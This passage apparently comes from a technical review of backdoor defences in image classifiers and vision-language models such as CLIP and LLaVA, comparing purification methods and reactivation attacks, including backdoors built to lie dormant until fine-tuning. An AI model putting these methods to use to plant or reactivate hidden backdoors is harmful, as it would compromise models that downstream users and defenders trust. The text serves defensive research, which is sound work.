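The result also depends on the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets on CIFAR-10, and they note that ten would have raised the clean network's ASR significantly. Their test shows that repaired networks relearn the backdoor more easily than clean networks learn it, but not how much more easily. Measuring the difference would require plotting ASR against the number of triggered images for both kinds of network.

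Exact purification ended with an average ASR of 2.2%, slightly below the never-poisoned network's 2.7%. It trains the network to ignore the trigger, which may make it more resistant than a network that has never seen the trigger, as with the third model in the two-weight example. A slow return therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is completely gone, though resistance matters more to a defender than whether traces remain.

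### The path back to the poisoned model

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues measured ASR along the straight line in weight space from each poisoned network, *W*₀ (*t* = 0), to its repaired version (*t* = 1). Wei and colleagues drew the same kind of line for plain fine-tuning. With exact purification, ASR stayed at 2% or less from the repaired end until the mixture was more than 80% poisoned network (*t* < 0.2). With the other methods, ASR had typically passed 20% soon after the halfway point on the way back to the poisoned network. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary removal stops at the first solution with a low ASR, which is still close to the poisoned network along this path, so a little retraining is enough to restore the backdoor.

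Moving the weights farther does not necessarily make the model safer, as the two-weight classifier shows. The repaired weights (5, 4) are 6.1 from the poisoned ones, and (5, −4) are 14.0 away. The weights (18, 17) are farther than either, at 15.7, but a triggered apple still scores −1, and the backdoor returns in the same eight steps as it does from (5, 4). The path measurement detects this, because the trigger starts working again as soon as *t* falls below 0.86 for both (5, 4) and (18, 17), compared with 0.4 for (5, −4).

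FST, an example from real networks, deliberately turns the final classifier away from its old direction, yet its average ASR after retraining was 94%. The important factor seems to be how far the model has moved in the directions that control the backdoor. A defender has the models at both ends of the path but can't measure ASR along it without the trigger.

### Path-aware minimisation

Path-aware minimisation (PAM) tries to push the network farther along the path. It trains on clean images and on images with BTI's reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. At each step it moves a distance *ρ* from the current weights *W* back towards the poisoned ones, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update *W*:

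$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2};\,x\Big),\,y\right)\right]$$

Ordinary training on reconstructed triggers slows down once the network classifies them correctly, because the loss is small. Closer to the poisoned network's weights, the backdoor still works and the gradient is larger. In the two-weight example, if repair has reached (5, 4) and the reconstruction is perfect, the gradient on the trigger's weight is 0.27. A step of *ρ* = 2 back towards (4, 10) leads to about (4.7, 6.0), where the triggered apple scores 1.3 and the gradient is 0.79. PAM uses this larger gradient, so it keeps reducing the trigger's weight after ordinary training would have nearly stopped.

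FT-SAM also computes its gradient at a shifted point, but the shift is in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When Min and colleagues combined that kind of shift with BTI's triggers, ASR still returned to 92–100%. PAM's success depended on shifting towards the poisoned network.

The step size controls the trade-off with clean accuracy. These are the results for Blended on a ResNet-18.

| *ρ* | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
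|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Steps of 0.3 and 0.5 give almost the same ASR after repair, but after retraining, ASR is nearly four times as high with the 0.3 step. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender facing an unknown attack wouldn't know which to use. They also suggest choosing the step size *ρ* so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%, which doesn't require the trigger. Taking the largest step that meets this rule would have worked well here.

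PAM did less well on harder data. In Min and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet results, clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, and ASR after retraining averaged 7.5%, compared with 1.4% for the never-poisoned network. ASR for SSBA was 14.3%. These results are worse than their claim of an accuracy drop of around two points and an average ASR after retraining below 4.5% on all three datasets.

PAM's resistance also depends on the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) retested it on vision transformers. PAM held up against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware, but not reliably against three others, including the wave-pattern attack SIG. BI-BAU, which the same study proposes, had an average ASR of 12.5% after one kind of reactivation, compared with 10.0% for an idealised unlearning method used as a reference. Most of the other methods in the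 study failed the test, which agrees with what Min and colleagues found on convolutional networks.

### Changing the trigger instead of the weights

Retraining requires access to the repaired model's weights. An attacker who can only send inputs to the model might instead alter the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, argue that most repaired models still contain dormant backdoors, which a slightly different trigger can reactivate.

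Their first piece of evidence is the *backdoor existence coefficient*. They find the neurons that react most to the trigger in the poisoned network and compare those neurons' activations on triggered images across models. With *S* for the similarity to the poisoned network in one layer, the layer's score is

$$\frac{S_{\text{repaired}}-S_{\text{clean}}}{1-S_{\text{clean}}}$$

and the coefficient is the average over layers. It is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the poisoned one. If the repaired network has a similarity of 0.8 in some layer and the clean one has 0.4, that layer scores 0.67. Repaired networks with an ASR near zero often had high coefficients, FST's most of all.

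This comparison is biased towards finding residue because the repaired network starts from the poisoned weights, while the clean network is trained separately. Even if the backdoor had vanished, the repaired network would probably resemble the poisoned one more closely than the clean one does, since triggered images also contain ordinary objects and the same neurons may respond to those. A network after exact purification would be a fairer zero point.

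More direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who looked for one small change to the trigger, at most 5% of the brightness range per pixel, that made repaired networks predict the target class again. They searched with full knowledge of the weights and with queries alone, and ran both tests on networks that had never been poisoned. The table gives average ASR, in percent, for seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

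| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 84.8 | 60.3 |
| FT-SAM | 4.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 |
| SAU | 2.1 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| FST | 2.4 | 96.5 | 55.3 |
| Never poisoned | not given | 85.0 | 57.0 |

The jump from 2% to over 90% is less alarming when compared with the last row, the clean network, whose ordinary adversarial weaknesses are enough for a small pattern to push most images into a chosen class. When the weights were known, the four methods averaged 92%, seven points above this control. With queries alone, they averaged 58%, compared with 57% for the control.

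The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the altered triggers succeeded 71.0% of the time on repaired networks and 39.8% on clean ones when the attacker knew the weights. Averaged over four combinations of dataset and network, the figures were 79.3% and 61.7%. Zhu and colleagues include every removal method in these averages, even Neural Cleanse, which had left four of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors fully working, so part of the gap comes from failed repairs. The results still suggest that some of the backdoor survives repair, particularly on Tiny ImageNet, but much less than the comparison with the original trigger implies.

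Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP. Altering the trigger raised average ASR from 26.8% to 80.5% in models treated with CleanCLIP, and from 56.8% to 92.1% in models treated with plain fine-tuning. Their comparison with clean models covers only image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the increase on CLIP is due to the backdoor.

Min and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they trained a small network to make a faint change to each image, so that a repaired classifier would behave as if it had been retrained. At first, the changes also fooled the never-poisoned classifier, so the team added a penalty for fooling a classifier after exact purification, which stood in for a clean one. The changes then raised the ASR of repaired classifiers by 66 points on average but had little effect on the never-poisoned one. This small effect is partly due to the penalty. Even so, no such changes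 could have affected the repaired and clean classifiers differently if both had responded to triggered images in the same way. Changes made for one removal method worked less well against the others, with an average ASR of 32%.

### Re-poisoning after pruning and after a weight edit

OrthoPurify, which deletes "hijacked" directions from a weight update, should leave less of the backdoor behind than a method that only disables neurons. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning repaired LLaVA models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. They compared OrthoPurify with Fine-Pruning, CLP and no defence against BadNets and TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the target phrase into an otherwise normal caption. The pruned models regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the OrthoPurify model's ASR rose much more slowly.

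Yang and colleagues infer that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. Their comparison doesn't establish this because it doesn't include a model that was never poisoned, so the edited model might relearn the backdoor faster than a clean one would, or at the same rate. The models they compared also started with different amounts of the backdoor intact. In the main tests, CLP had left an ASR of 60% for BadNets and 51% for TrojVLM, so much of the backdoor still worked before any re-poisoning began. Fine-Pruning had brought both below 4%, which makes it the more informative comparison.

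Another of their experiments shows that a model can reach an ASR of zero with the supposed backdoor directions still in place. Instead of these hijacked directions, Yang and colleagues removed an equal number of the directions that the poisoned update shared most closely with clean training. ASR fell to zero for WaNet and for ISSBA, which hides a different trigger in each image, and the caption score dropped by about 11 points. These backdoors stopped working because they also relied on directions that the model uses for its ordinary task. Training that restored those directions might restore the backdoors too, but the experiment did not test this.

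### Backdoors designed to survive

Most of the attacks in these tests were not designed with removal in mind. In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who expects the user to fine-tune the model. They prepared a pretrained vision transformer so that its backdoor was inactive on delivery and ordinary fine-tuning on clean data would activate it. The attacker didn't need to know the user's data. On five datasets, ASR was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% after it, and clean accuracy stayed within two points of a normal model's. In the same experiment, fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to between 4% and 64%.

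Here the backdoor appears without any new poisoned examples. Clean data can't teach a model to respond to a trigger, so this is stronger evidence of a hidden link than a backdoor that returns after retraining on triggered images. Li and colleagues don't report the ASR for the same trigger on a normal model after the same fine-tuning, a comparison that would rule out an adversarial weakness. That explanation is unlikely, though, because the ASR was very low before fine-tuning, when the prepared model behaved much like a clean one.

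Ordinary backdoors can show a milder form of this. In the tests of latent reconstruction, clean fine-tuning fully restored a BadNets backdoor that pruning had weakened. The recovery stage of a removal method also trains on clean data, so researchers need to measure ASR after recovery as well as after the perturbation.

A different kind of attack is designed to keep the original trigger working throughout. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, argue that a backdoor lasts longest when triggered images lie in a region with few clean images. Removal methods that train on clean data then get almost no gradient there, just as clean photographs gave no gradient on the trigger's weight in the two-weight classifier. In tests on four image datasets, the attack had an ASR above 99% before any defence. After defences based on fine-tuning, its ASR was 50 to 85 points higher than that of the strongest rival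 attacks. A pruning defence found no neurons to remove at any cut-off.

BadCLIP resists removal for nearly the opposite reason, since its triggered images lie among real images of the target. A removal method that works against one attack may therefore fail against the other, and tests on BadNets and Blended would not reveal either failure.

### What remains untested for PAR

PAR may resist reactivation better than CleanCLIP because its loss rewards distance from the poisoned model. Results on classifiers partly support this, since PAM's resistance grew as it pushed networks farther along the path. But PAM uses a reconstructed trigger to choose the direction. PAR doesn't, so rotating the image and text embeddings together could satisfy its loss without weakening the backdoor.

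Min and colleagues did not test PAR, and Zhu and colleagues tested only plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP on CLIP. Singh and colleagues poisoned a cleaned model again and checked that PAR could remove the second backdoor, but this does not show whether the first backdoor was gone or only suppressed. They used a full round of poisoning, which would have succeeded on a clean model too, and did not measure whether the backdoor came back with fewer poisoned examples than it had needed the first time.

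The triangle overlay still worked in retrieval after PAR, so no retraining test is needed to show that some of its backdoor remains. The striped overlay would be a better case for the test, because PAR almost eliminated its effect on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues have already applied PAR to a CLIP model without a backdoor, which could serve as the control. Training the control and the previously backdoored model on the same small, increasing numbers of triggered pairs would show whether the previously backdoored model learns the backdoor faster. The control needs to have gone through PAR too, because PAR changes the whole model and might by itself make any new backdoor easier or harder to learn.

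A defender can't run this test on an unknown backdoor. They could plant their own, remove it and see how quickly it returns, but the result might not apply to the attacker's backdoor. In the retriever experiments by Xu and colleagues, the attacker's backdoor lasted longer than the planted one.
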